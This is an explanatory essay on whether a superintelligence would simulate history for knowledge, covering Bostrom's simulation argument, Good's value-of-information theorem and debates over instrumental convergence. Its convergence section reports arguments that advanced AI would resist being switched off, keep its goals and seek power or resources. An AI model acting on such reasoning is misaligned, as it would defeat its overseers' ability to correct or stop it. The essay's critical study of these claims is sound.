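# Would a superintelligence run historical simulations? The argument from the instrumental value of knowledge

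## What the question asks, and how to judge it

A historical simulation is a computation that models an actual or possible past in enough detail to answer questions about it. Some philosophers and scientists think a superintelligence would run such simulations whatever its ultimate goals, because knowledge helps with almost any goal and simulation yields knowledge. Others reply that a superintelligence would already know its own past and would learn nothing from simulating it.

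A *superintelligence* here means an agent that greatly exceeds human ability in practically every intellectual task. This definition leaves open how much the agent knows. It could out-argue every living historian of Rome and still not know what an emperor wrote to a general in a letter that burned before anyone copied it. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, covers this point, and one participant adds that it's hard to know in advance how well such an agent would model extremely complex, chaotic systems. A good deal of the dispute depends on whether being far cleverer than us implies knowing everything that ever happened.

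An agent's *final goal* is what it wants for its own sake. It wants other things instrumentally, because they help it achieve that goal. A *convergent instrumental goal* is something that agents with very different final goals would all want instrumentally. For example, an agent that wants to protect coral reefs and one that wants to fill warehouses with steel would both need electricity, though neither wants it for its own sake. Nobody knows what a superintelligence's final goals would be, but if some instrumental goals are convergent, we can still predict a little of what it would do.

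In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) uses the term *ancestor simulation* for a simulation of the whole mental history of humankind, detailed enough that the simulated people are conscious. He assumes that the right computational structure can produce experience in silicon as well as in neurons. A historical simulation doesn't have to include conscious people, and could simply model Roman harvests, tax receipts and troop movements. An agent might therefore have excellent reasons to run historical simulations without having any reason to run ancestor simulations.

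The two also have different standards of success. Bostrom requires only that the simulated people notice nothing wrong. His simulator can leave out the interior of the Earth, fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks through a microscope, and edit the brain of anyone who spots an error. A simulator trying to answer a question needs the run to be accurate about what it is studying, and an edit that keeps the inhabitants fooled could easily distort the result.

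### Three things a simulator might want to know

The fall of Rome is a convenient example. Historians usually date the end of the western empire to 476, when the general Odoacer deposed the boy emperor Romulus Augustulus, and they still argue about the causes. A superintelligence interested in the fall could use simulation in three different ways.

A superintelligence could attempt a *reconstruction*, a simulation run to find out what actually happened. Suppose it wants to know how much revenue the western Roman government lost when the Vandals took Carthage in 439, and how many soldiers went unpaid as a result. No full set of accounts survives. The superintelligence could simulate many candidate versions of the fifth century, discard those that don't leave behind the coins, ruins and texts we find today, and read the figures off the rest. The result would be a fact about one history, or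 a range of possible values if the surviving evidence doesn't settle the matter.

Or it could make a *counterfactual run*, to find out what would have happened had something been different. In 468 the eastern emperor sent a large fleet, with western support, to retake North Africa, and the Vandals destroyed much of it with fire ships. Would the western empire have lasted another century if the fleet had won? To answer this, the agent needs a good model of the Mediterranean in 468. It then changes the outcome of the battle and runs the model forward. It can't check this result against coins and ruins, because the events that follow the change never happened.

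In a *survey of possible histories*, the agent runs many simulations to find out how often a kind of outcome occurs among civilisations. It might start ten thousand agrarian empires with different coastlines, crops and diseases, and count how many break up for good and how many reunite, as China repeatedly did. Accuracy about the real Rome hardly matters here, but the starting conditions must be a fair sample of the civilisations the agent is asking about, and the runs must unfold as unsimulated histories would.

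In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) mentions a motive of this last sort, which is that a simulator might want to investigate how non-simulated civilisations develop. He brings it up while discussing Preston Greene's argument against experiments to find out whether we live in a simulation. If the inhabitants got proof that they were simulated, their history would diverge from the unsimulated histories that the run was supposed to represent, and the run would lose value for a simulator with this motive.

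An argument against one of these uses may not apply to the others. Even if a superintelligence had no need to reconstruct the fifth century, it might still want to know what a Roman victory in 468 would have led to.

### Bostrom's argument and the term for motive

The question of why anyone would simulate history owes most of its prominence to Bostrom's 2003 paper, though the motives of simulators were not his main subject. He calls a civilisation *posthuman* once it has acquired most of the technology that physical law and its supplies of matter and energy allow. He then argues that at least one of three propositions is true:

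1. Almost no civilisations at our level ever reach a posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations have an interest in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone whose experiences are like ours lives in a simulation.

The reasoning is a matter of counting heads. Let $f_P$ be the fraction of human-level technological civilisations that become posthuman, $\overline{N}$ the average number of ancestor simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs, and $\overline{H}$ the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it reaches that stage. Bostrom takes each simulation to contain about as many people as a real history. For every civilisation, then, there are on average $\overline{H}$ unsimulated people and $f_P\,\overline{N}\,\overline{H}$ simulated ones, so the simulated fraction is

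$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P\,\overline{N}\,\overline{H}}{f_P\,\overline{N}\,\overline{H} + \overline{H}}$$

The $\overline{H}$ cancels. Bostrom next splits $\overline{N}$ into two factors, $\overline{N} = f_I\,\overline{N_I}$, where $f_I$ is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations and $\overline{N_I}$ is the average number that the interested ones run. This gives

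$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P\, f_I\,\overline{N_I}}{f_P\, f_I\,\overline{N_I} + 1}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested one runs a million. The product is 1,000, and $f_{sim}$ is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. $f_I$ would have to fall to one in 100,000 to bring the simulated fraction down to one half with the other numbers unchanged. If each interested civilisation ran a billion simulations, $f_I$ would have to fall to one in a hundred million.

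Of the three factors, $f_P$ is a matter of survival. Bostrom takes $\overline{N_I}$ to be enormous on the strength of his estimates of future computing power. Everything about motive therefore sits in $f_I$. (One might object that motive leaks into $\overline{N_I}$ as well, since a simulator that wants one answer may stop after one run. But Bostrom words his second proposition in terms of a "significant number" of simulations, which in effect puts so modest a simulator among the uninterested.)

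He also defines $f_I$ broadly, counting a civilisation as interested if it contains some individuals who want to run ancestor simulations and have the resources to run a significant number of them. For $f_I$ to be close to zero, there would have to be what he calls a strong convergence among advanced civilisations, with virtually all of them either lacking such individuals or having laws that reliably stop them.

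Bostrom suggests that posthumans might not run ancestor simulations because of an ethical ban or because they lose the desire to. They might find recreation an inefficient way to get pleasure when they can stimulate the brain's reward centres directly. The simulations might also have negligible scientific value to them, which he calls "not too implausible" given how far their intellect would surpass ours.

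The whole dispute starts from that one-sentence remark. Bostrom doesn't say why a superior intellect would find evidence about history worthless. One could just as well suppose that a better mind learns more from the same evidence, as a good detective learns more from a footprint.

The simulation argument gives no reason to expect that advanced intelligences will simulate their past, though people sometimes treat it as one. $f_I$ goes into the formula as an unknown, so any case for a large $f_I$ needs a separate argument. In 2003 Bostrom recommended spreading one's credence roughly evenly over the three propositions, and in 2025 he wrote that there is no very strong evidence for or against any of them.

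It might be easy to argue that a civilisation of our own descendants would run historical simulations. Bostrom notes that many humans would like to run ancestor simulations if they could afford to, and a few rich enthusiasts per civilisation would be enough. The argument is harder to make for a single superintelligence that had taken charge of its world, because there may be no enthusiasts left with resources of their own. Its reason for simulating history would have to come from its own goals. Since we don't know those goals, a general prediction needs a reason that would hold for nearly any goals.

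### The argument from the value of knowledge

Knowledge is the obvious candidate for a motive. This report leaves out entertainment and virtual museums, because they depend on tastes that a superintelligence may not have. It also leaves out bringing back the dead, which *Very Accurate Ancestor Simulation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends as feasible. An agent would do that for the sake of the dead, regardless of what it learned in the process.

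With those motives gone, the argument has five premises:

1. For most final goals, knowledge is useful.
2. Knowledge of history is among the useful kinds.
3. Simulation supplies some of that knowledge, beyond what the agent already has.
4. No cheaper source supplies it.
5. No stronger reason forbids the simulation.

If all five hold, then most superintelligences would run historical simulations, whatever they ultimately wanted.

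"Useful" here refers to the *value of information*, which is how much better an agent expects to do if it can learn something before it decides. A fact that could not change any decision has no value on this measure. A defender of premise 2 therefore has to identify decisions that a superintelligence would make differently if it knew more about the past, and the general interest of Roman history is not enough. Premise 4 compares simulation with other methods, including excavation, coarse statistical models that contain no individuals, and *retrodiction*, which means inferring a past state from a later state and the laws that connect them.

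The premises also have to be true of the same piece of knowledge. Suppose the agent could easily learn the history relevant to its decisions from old tax records, and would need a detailed simulation only for facts that don't affect those decisions, such as what Romulus Augustulus ate on a particular morning. Then historical knowledge would be useful and simulation would supply historical knowledge, but the agent would still have no reason to simulate anything.

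Moderate confidence in each premise justifies much less confidence in all five together. A reader who thinks each premise is 80% likely, assuming the earlier ones are true, should think the argument has about a 33% chance of succeeding. The probability that a superintelligence runs historical simulations could be higher, since it might have some other reason to run them.

The best-known reply is the complete-record objection, which attacks premise 3. In *Reality Is Not a Simulation and Why It Matters* (2023), the physicist Marcelo Gleiser argues that posthuman intelligences would have little interest in simulating their ancestors because they would already have collected enough knowledge of their past. He had made the same point more tentatively in Public Radio East's *Why Reality Is Not a Video Game and Why It Matters* (2017), introducing it with "It seems to me". Gleiser can grant that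 knowledge is useful, even knowledge of history, and still hold that such beings would learn nothing new from a simulation.

His other complaints in the same passage concern other premises. He expects advanced minds to find looking forward more interesting than looking back, which casts doubt on premise 2. He calls simulating an entire universe a colossal waste of time and energy, which is an objection about resources, though Bostrom never supposed that a simulator would need to simulate the entire universe. He also doubts that we can have any insight into the motives of such beings. That doubt has some force against anyone who imagines posthumans with human curiosity, but less against the five premises, because an appeal to convergent instrumental goals is meant to work without insight into the agent's psychology.

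Gleiser states the objection fairly loosely. He doesn't say what the posthumans' knowledge would be "enough" for, or how they would have acquired it. A stricter version gives the agent a *complete record*, meaning explicit knowledge of everything that happened in one actual history, at whatever level of detail is in question. An agent with a complete record of the fifth century has no use for a reconstruction of it, almost by definition. It is much less clear that the agent could infer from the record what would have followed a Roman victory in 468, or how often empires like Rome's break up for good.

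The importance of the objection depends largely on how widely it applies. Bostrom asked what could make almost every advanced civilisation lose interest in simulating its past. A change in desires would have to override a great variety of tastes. But if every sufficiently advanced intellect came to possess a complete record of the past, and that record left nothing for simulation to teach, none of them would need to run simulations for knowledge, whatever their goals.

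## Whether most goals give an agent reason to seek knowledge

The case for expecting historical simulations begins with the premise that knowledge is useful for most final goals. This seems intuitive, since agents usually pursue their goals better when they know more about the world. For the case to work, the premise must also hold for agents whose goals are nothing like ours, and it must support a prediction about what those agents would do. The second requirement is harder to meet.

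### The convergence claim and its limits

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would try to preserve itself, keep its present goals and acquire resources, unless its designers did something specific to prevent this. A system that wants to produce steel, for instance, expects less steel if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't care about its own existence.

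Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed Omohundro's argument into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that several instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people can have an instrumental reason to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling any urge to do it.

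Bostrom lists five convergent goals: survival, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He discusses knowledge under cognitive enhancement. Better thinking tends to produce better decisions, and he writes that, for similar reasons, agents will tend to value "many kinds of information".

He then spends much of the passage on exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advisers may need little knowledge of its own. Acquiring knowledge takes time and effort, and storing it takes space. An agent might even have a final goal that involves not knowing certain things. Some flaws in reasoning are also not worth fixing. Suppose an agent thinks that rain tomorrow is 60% likely and that a dry day is also 60% likely. A bookmaker can sell it two tickets for 60 each, one paying 100 if it rains and the other paying 100 if it stays dry, and make 20 whatever the weather.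 But an agent that never meets such a bookmaker loses little by being inconsistent, and making its beliefs consistent takes effort. Bostrom's example from biology is the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

He does expect cognitive enhancement to be very valuable in one situation, when an agent has more or less unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it likes. Better cognition could then make an enormous difference to what the agent achieves. The superintelligence that people imagine simulating Rome is roughly this kind of agent, but it could badly want a better mind without wanting to know the details of Roman history.

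### Why free information doesn't hurt an ideal agent

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the value of information is never negative in formal models. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967, and each step depends on an assumption that can fail.

An agent has to choose one act $a$ from a list. It doesn't know which state $s$ the world is in, but it gives each state a probability $p(s)$. Let $u(a,s)$ be how well things turn out, by the agent's own lights, if it does $a$ in state $s$. Nothing here restricts what the agent wants, so $u$ could count healthy reefs or warehouses full of steel. If the agent chooses without looking any further, the best it can expect is

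$$V_0 = \max_a \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Call the act that achieves this $a^*$. Now suppose the agent can observe a signal $e$ for free before it chooses. Once it has seen $e$, it replaces $p(s)$ with the updated probability $p(s \mid e)$ and picks the best act on that basis. Before it looks, it doesn't know which signal will come up, so it averages over the possible signals:

$$V_1 = \sum_e p(e)\,\max_a \sum_s p(s \mid e)\,u(a,s)$$

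An agent that doesn't look has to pick one act for all the cases together, while an agent that looks can pick a different act for each signal. To compare them, imagine an agent that looks and then does $a^*$ regardless:

$$V_1 \;\ge\; \sum_e p(e) \sum_s p(s \mid e)\,u(a^*,s) \;=\; \sum_s p(s)\,u(a^*,s) \;=\; V_0$$

The inequality holds because $a^*$ is still on the list after the agent has looked, so the best available act is at least as good as $a^*$ whatever the signal. The next equality holds because averaging the updated probabilities over all the signals, weighted by how likely each signal is, gives back the original probabilities.

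So looking is, on average, at least as good as not looking, and the two are equally good if $a^*$ remains a best act after every possible signal. This is why information that can't change a decision has no value. In a particular case, a free signal can still mislead an agent into a worse choice than it would have made without the signal.

David Blackwell, also a statistician, had proved a more general result in the early 1950s. Suppose you can turn one signal into another just by adding noise, without knowing the true state. Blackwell showed that the original is then at least as valuable as the noisy version to every expected-utility maximiser, whatever its goals and starting probabilities. For example, suppose a scout is right 90% of the time. If you reverse a random one in eight of the scout's reports, they will be right 80% of the time. No ideal agent has any reason to prefer the 80% reports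 if both are free.

The converse is also true, and it matters more here. If neither signal is equivalent to a noisy version of the other, some agents do better with one and some with the other. Whether a survey of coral reefs is more valuable than a survey of iron ore therefore depends on the agent's goals.

### A possible hostile neighbour

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.2 to there being a hostile neighbour beyond the region it has explored. It can use 10 units of resources to arm itself, which protects it completely, or stay unarmed and lose 60 units if the neighbour exists.

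If the agent stays unarmed, it loses 12 units on average, so without further information it arms and loses 10. Four times out of five, the neighbour doesn't exist and those 10 units are wasted. With perfect information, the agent would arm only when the neighbour exists, and its expected loss would fall to $0.2 \times 10 = 2$. Perfect information is therefore worth 8 units.

Now give the agent a scout who is right 80% of the time, whether or not the neighbour exists. The scout raises the alarm with probability $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$, and half of these alarms are genuine. After an alarm the agent would lose 30 units on average by staying unarmed, so it arms. The scout reports that all is clear with probability 0.68. The neighbour still exists in about 6% of those cases, but the expected loss from staying unarmed is now only about 3.5 units, so the agent saves its resources.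 Overall it expects to lose

$$0.32 \times 10 + 0.04 \times 60 = 5.6$$

and the scout is worth 4.4 units. The 0.04 is the probability that the neighbour exists and the scout misses it. In those cases the agent loses 60 units, when without the scout it would have armed and lost 10.

If the agent initially gives the neighbour only a 1% probability, the same scout has no value. An alarm raises the probability to about 4%, and at that level the agent loses 2.3 units on average by staying unarmed. That is less than it would lose by arming, so it would stay unarmed whatever the scout reported.

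| Expected loss, in units of resources | Neighbour 20% likely | Neighbour 1% likely |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 10 | 0.6 |
| Scout who is right 80% of the time | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Perfect information | 2 | 0.1 |

The scout is useful when the initial probability is between about 5% and 44%. Below that range, the agent wouldn't arm even after an alarm, and above it, the agent would arm even after an all-clear.

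Because the calculation is in units of resources, it gives the same result for the agent that protects coral reefs and the agent that fills warehouses with steel. This assumes that each agent can use extra resources and that, over this range, each unit is about equally useful to it. Some agents don't fit these assumptions. An agent that wants only one easily obtained object, and already has it, might not mind losing 60 units. But for the many goals that do take resources, the scout is valuable because the neighbour threatens the resources they all depend on.

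### When an agent does better not to know

Good's proof assumes that gathering evidence uses up nothing the agent values, that gathering it changes neither the probabilities of the states nor the value of the acts, and that the agent will maximise expected utility afterwards.

The simplest exception is when knowledge costs more than it is worth. If the scout charges 5 units, the agent should do without the report, which is worth only 4.4. Seeking knowledge may also take too much time. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines an agent, Sia, whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to enhance her own cognition would only delay the milk.

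Other agents can also make knowledge harmful. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that public information can leave everyone worse off. Suppose two farmers each have a harvest worth 100, and a flood will destroy one of the two, with equal odds for each. If both farmers dislike risk, they'll agree to share what survives before they know whose harvest it will be, which guarantees them 50 each. But if a public forecast reveals which farm will flood before they've signed, the farmer who will be spared won't sign. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 or nothing, so both would prefer no forecast. A private forecast can similarly hurt the farmer who has it. If the other farmer knows that she has one, he'll be suspicious of any contract she offers, even if he never learns what the forecast was.

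Bostrom, too, notes that the formal result assumes that agents aren't transparent to one another. A superintelligence with no rivals or trading partners would mostly avoid this limitation, but one that expected to bargain with its equals would still face it.

Gallow describes a stranger case, in which Sia, who wants only paperclips, gives some up to stay ignorant. At the second of two stages, she can hand over one paperclip or keep it. A predictor who is never wrong has already given her 100 paperclips if he foresaw that she would hand it over, and nothing otherwise. At the first stage, Sia can give up 90 paperclips to stop the predictor from telling her what he predicted. Gallow supposes that she chooses whichever act she would be gladdest to learn she had chosen. If she knows the prediction, she'll keep the paperclip, because handing it over would only lose her one. The predictor will have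 foreseen this, so she gains nothing. If she doesn't know the prediction, she'll hand the paperclip over, because learning that she had done so would tell her she has the 100. She then gains $100 - 90 - 1 = 9$. If Sia takes her own future choices as given, which Gallow calls being *sophisticated*, she gives up the 90. If she's *resolute*, meaning she can stick to a plan, she accepts the information, hands over the one paperclip anyway, and gains 99. Ignorance is worth 90 paperclips to the sophisticated Sia because she can't trust her later self, and the predictor has already acted on what that self will do.

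Agents that don't maximise expected utility may also turn down free information. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, an agent can rationally give extra weight to bad outcomes. One such agent starts from the worst outcome and counts each improvement on it at the cube of its probability. Suppose it faces the hostile neighbour at 20%, with a free scout available. If it uses the scout it has a 96% chance of losing no more than 10 units, which it counts as about 0.885, and a 64% chance of losing nothing, which it counts as about 0.262. It therefore values using the scout at

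$$-60 + 0.885 \times 50 + 0.262 \times 10 \approx -13.1$$

The agent prefers to arm without the scout, which is a certain loss of 10. It could listen to the scout and arm anyway, but it can foresee that an all-clear would just barely persuade it to stay unarmed. So it's better off, by its own standards, not listening.

Of these exceptions, only the resources needed to gain knowledge are a factor in nearly every decision. The others arise only when the agent faces a distrustful trading partner, faces a remarkably accurate predictor, or has an unusual attitude to risk. An agent that could commit itself to a plan would avoid the last two of these.

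### What the formal model of convergence leaves out

Good's theorem applies to one agent making one decision. The convergence thesis is a broader claim about what most agents would pursue, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to make it mathematically precise in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions. At each step the agent distributes its resources among the regions and acts in each one, choosing the whole sequence to reach the final state it values most. They then prove that if the agent can extract resources from a region it doesn't care about without permanent loss, and if those resources let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy extracts some. The result also covers a region the agent does care about, provided the gain elsewhere is bigger than anything it could lose in that region.

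The reasoning resembles Good's. An agent can leave spare resources unused, just as it can ignore a free signal, so having spare resources never makes its best plan worse.

Information, however, has no role in the model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that assuming an agent can always maximise expected utility amounts to assuming that it's "more or less omniscient", and an omniscient agent has nothing to find out. In their Bit Universe example, an agent that wants as many 1s as possible spends energy to turn 0s into 1s, and it always knows which bits are which. If it didn't, and a given bit was equally likely to be a 0 or a 1, flipping that bit would use energy for no expected gain. If the agent could first check each bit without using energy, it could flip only the 0s.

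They suggest, as a topic for future research, that a model of agents with limited reasoning might reveal further convergent goals, including computing power and information about logical truths that are hard to compute. They prove nothing about this. The outcome of a simulation is a truth of this kind, since it follows from the starting conditions and the rules, and an agent could know both without knowing the outcome.

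Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, thinks the theorems establish little. He writes that it is hardly surprising that an agent strips a region it doesn't care about, and that the designers could prevent this by making it care a great deal about the region where people live. He also thinks Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals with the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Gallow draws the same distinction. Being a billionaire might help him, but he won't try to become one, given the time it would take and the likelihood of failure.

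Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The case for historical simulation requires only the much weaker claim that an agent would use some of its computing power to find things out. His distinction still applies, because a useful answer may not be worth what the agent gives up to get it. His objection that the theorems ignore what designers actually choose has less force against the value of information, because Good's result holds for each utility function separately, regardless of how goals are distributed across possible agents. But the goals designers give an agent strongly affect which facts would change its decisions.

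### Would an agent with random goals want to know more?

Gallow tests the convergence thesis by supposing that we know nothing about what Sia wants. He represents her desires by giving a number to every complete way the world could be, drawing the numbers independently from distributions that are symmetric around the same mean. He then asks what she would probably choose.

For any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. But her random desires bias her towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards acts that give her more choices later. Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, resources or cognitive enhancement. He thinks enhancement may, if anything, leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what her enhanced self will choose.

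This seems to conflict with Good's theorem, which holds for any desires, but Good and Gallow let an agent care about different things. Good assumes that arming against a neighbour who exists is equally valuable whether or not the agent looked first. Gallow treats arming after a look and arming without one as parts of different complete histories and gives each history its own random value, so Sia might hate having looked.

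Even so, Gallow's method favours gathering information when the agent gives up nothing to get it. Suppose Sia has to choose between two acts, and can first look to see which of several equally likely states she is in. Suppose also that the value she places on each outcome is drawn independently from the same normal distribution. She then prefers to look about 58% of the time with two possible states, about 85% with ten, and almost always with a hundred. Looking lets her take the better act in each state, whereas without looking she must choose one act for every state, and its good and bad results largely cancel out. This is an instance of the bias Gallow identifies towards choices that lead to more choices.

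The calculation favors knowledge in one way by assuming random desires, which make every difference between states matter to Sia's decision. Most goals that people discuss ignore nearly all such differences. An agent that cares only about the number of paperclips won't choose differently after learning who won a battle in 468, unless the battle is somehow relevant to paperclips.

One commenter on an online draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that comparing whole plans two at a time misses the point of convergence, which is about first steps. The commenter's example was an agent that can alter the world slightly at each of a million steps, and can use an early step to improve its technology so that every later alteration is ten times as large. Any two complete plans might be equally likely to suit a random set of desires, yet nearly all the best plans would begin with the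 improvement. Gallow replied that two of the biases he had described work in opposite directions here. More plans begin with the improvement, but those plans may be less predictable, and he had no idea which effect would be larger. The commenter suggested setting up the case so that neither bias applies.

Another objection was that similar worlds should have similar value for an agent, so Gallow shouldn't draw their values independently. This seems right, and it matters a good deal for information. If Sia cares about roughly the same things whether or not she has looked, Gallow's setup comes close to Good's, and she would rarely have a reason to refuse a free look. When a reader doubted that his models matched reality, Gallow answered that he had used the most natural way he could find to spread probability over desires, and he asked for a better one.

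The criticism weakens the claim that agents would converge on power or cognitive enhancement more than it weakens the claim that they would accept useful information if they had to give up nothing for it. But a simulator would have to use resources to get its information.

### More knowledge rather than what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Sharadin argues that whether an action promotes a goal depends on which alternative it is compared with. On his account, doing one thing *rather than* another promotes a goal if the agent is more likely to achieve the goal by doing the first than by doing the second. He rejects comparing every action with doing nothing, because then doing nothing could never promote a goal, although keeping quiet might be the only way for a job applicant to get hired. He finds similar counterexamples to other fixed baselines.

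Bostrom's claim about resources is then ambiguous. Almost any agent does better with extreme amounts of resources than with none, but many do no better with extreme amounts than with moderate amounts. If you want a stick of gum from the corner shop, you're as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

Sharadin's argument is about resources, but it also applies to knowledge. Knowing a fair amount rather than nothing helps with almost any goal. An agent trying to save coral reefs, for example, needs to know where they are. But this doesn't show that almost any agent would do better by knowing everything about the fifth century than by knowing what a good library contains. Sharadin also points out that a reason can be extremely weak. A superintelligence might therefore have some reason to learn more Roman history but always have a better reason to do something else.

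Bostrom's example of an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips suggests a reply. Once the agent has made them, it can use further resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check raises the probability of success a little, so if the agent has nothing better to do, it never stops. By this reasoning, even the gum buyer could use more than a dollar, because it could spend the extra money checking that it had really bought gum.

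The reply works only if checking uses up nothing that the agent would rather have. It also shows that an agent can want unlimited knowledge about a very narrow subject. The paperclip maker wants ever more certainty about 32 objects, and it might spend a galaxy's worth of energy inspecting them without ever studying the fall of Rome. It would be interested in other civilisations only if it thought one of them might threaten the paperclips.

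### From knowledge in general to one piece of it

Even if almost every goal makes some knowledge worth having, it doesn't follow that the same knowledge is worth having for almost every goal. An agent that protects reefs needs to know about ocean chemistry, and an agent that stockpiles steel needs to know where the ore is. Both have reason to seek knowledge, but there may be nothing that both have reason to know.

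The hostile neighbour is different because it threatens the resources that both agents use. But the value of a report still depends on what the agent already believes. The first scout is worth 4.4 units when the neighbour is 20% likely. A second scout, equally reliable and making independent mistakes, adds only 0.32, cutting the expected loss from 5.6 to 5.28. When the two disagree, their reports cancel out and the agent's estimate returns to 20%. Similarly, one more source might add very little for a superintelligence that has already read everything we've written about the past.

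Several pieces of information can be valuable together even when each is worthless alone. At a probability of 1%, one or two scouts are worth nothing, but three are worth about 0.18 units together, because the agent would arm if all three raised the alarm. Someone who thinks that a superintelligence would study history could reasonably argue that the same is true of many historical facts, but they would still have to name a decision that those facts together would change.

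Historical knowledge is convergently useful only if it could change a choice that agents with different goals share, given what the agent already knows. Knowing how often a rising power attacks a weaker neighbour might qualify, but knowing the date on which a Roman paymaster ran out of coin probably wouldn't.

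## Which decisions simulated history could improve

A superintelligence has an instrumental reason to simulate history only if the results could change one of its decisions. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven things an advanced civilisation might use detailed simulations for. The list was meant to help work out what kind of simulation we most probably live in, if we live in one, but it also serves as a catalogue of motives. Three of the uses (entertainment, bringing back the dead, and controlling what most observers in the universe experience) have little to do with knowledge. For the others, and for a few that later writers have added, we can ask what the agent has to decide, what it doesn't know, and what it would have to want for the answer to matter to it.

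### How many rivals there are and what they want

A superintelligence that planned to spread through space would have to decide how much of its resources to use for defence, and whether to announce itself or hide. The right choices depend on how many other superintelligences it will meet and what they want. If it has never met one, it has to estimate both with only itself as an example.

Turchin and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence could simulate many possible civilisations to see how often each outcome occurs. They call this a *Fermi simulation*, after the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in a universe with so many places for them to live. *Our Reality* (Miller and Turchin, 2025) develops the idea using a *paperclip maximiser*, a superintelligence that wants as much as possible of something we would find pointless. It simulates many histories in which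 biological life goes on to build a superintelligence, and notes which kinds tend to result. It can then decide how many resources to devote to its military, and start working out which other superintelligences it could trade with. Miller and Turchin think it makes sense to start from evolved species, because there are far fewer kinds of evolved mind than kinds of possible superintelligence.

A survey of simulated histories could only partly tell the agent how many rival superintelligences to expect. The number depends on how often life begins, how often life leads to a technological civilisation, and how often such a civilisation produces a superintelligence that spreads. Simulating histories like ours helps mainly with estimating the last of these. If the agent expects 1,000 technological civilisations in the region it can reach, and one in five produces an expanding superintelligence,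 it should prepare for about 200 rivals. If the figure is one in 5,000, it will probably meet none. But if the agent can't tell whether to expect 1,000 civilisations or none, because it doesn't know how easily life begins, simulating chemistry on young planets would be more useful than simulating histories.

The survey also has no value if every possible result would lead to the same decision. Miller and Turchin note that this could happen if intelligent life is so rare, and the universe expanding so fast, that the agent will almost certainly never meet a rival. It could also happen if strategic reasoning makes all superintelligences predictable to one another, whatever their origins. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) raises the related possibility that nearly all civilisations that fail to give their AI the goals they intended end up with AIs that have the same goals. An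 agent might discover such uniformity from a few runs and would then have little reason to continue.

In the discussion under *Our Reality*, one commenter doubted that people like us could come up with a superintelligence the simulator hadn't already thought of. That's probably right, but the simulator could know every possible kind of superintelligence and still not know which kinds are common. Another commenter asked how often a civilisation capable of such simulations would have anything to learn from them. The reply was that the simulation would use very few resources compared with the value of learning about enemies and trading partners. This doesn't really answer the question, since a simulation that teaches nothing is a waste however few resources it uses. A better answer is that how common each kind is may depend on the accidents of many different histories, and the simulator has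 observed only one.

A third commenter pointed out that the simulator needn't be a paperclip maximiser. A superintelligence that shared its makers' values and was expanding into space would also want to know whom it would meet.

### Partners out of reach

An agent might also want to cooperate with superintelligences it will never meet. In *acausal trade*, two agents with no contact each do something the other values, because each predicts that the other will do its part only if it does its own. The trade therefore depends entirely on how well each can predict what the other would do.

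Simulated history could help a superintelligence decide which distant agents to do favours for and how many resources to use on them. Suppose one agent wants there to be coral reefs and another wants there to be steel, no matter where, and the two are too far apart ever to exchange a signal. The steel agent has warm, shallow seas it could spare, and the reef agent has iron-rich asteroids it doesn't need. If each uses these to make what the other wants, there will be more reefs and more steel than if they had ignored each other. But neither agent knows what distant superintelligences want, how common each sort is, or whether they would reciprocate. A survey of possible histories could help with the first two questions. To predict whether the others would reciprocate, an agent would also need an accurate model of how they make decisions.

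Bostrom uses the term *cosmic host* for whatever beings have preferences that prevail at the largest scale, which might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. He suggests that members of the host could coordinate by modelling one another's choices. They may also have a reason to model much weaker beings. One member might want a person in some undeveloped civilisation to act in a certain way because it expects another member to model her and respond to what she does. Bostrom says the host can presumably run vast numbers of human-like histories. A need to model weaker beings could give it a reason to do so.

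*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that radically different civilisations may reason too differently to model one another reliably. It also distinguishes acausal trade from *evidential cooperation*, in which an agent cooperates because it takes its choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. The more similar the agents are, the more reason they have to cooperate. Simulated histories could show an agent roughly how many others think as it does. If hardly any do, it has little to gain from cooperating this way.

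Some advanced civilisations might not want to influence anyone. One of the essay's examples is a civilisation that goes dormant for billions of years, until a colder universe makes computation more efficient. Such a civilisation would presumably postpone its historical simulations too, except any that could help it decide how to guard its resources while dormant.

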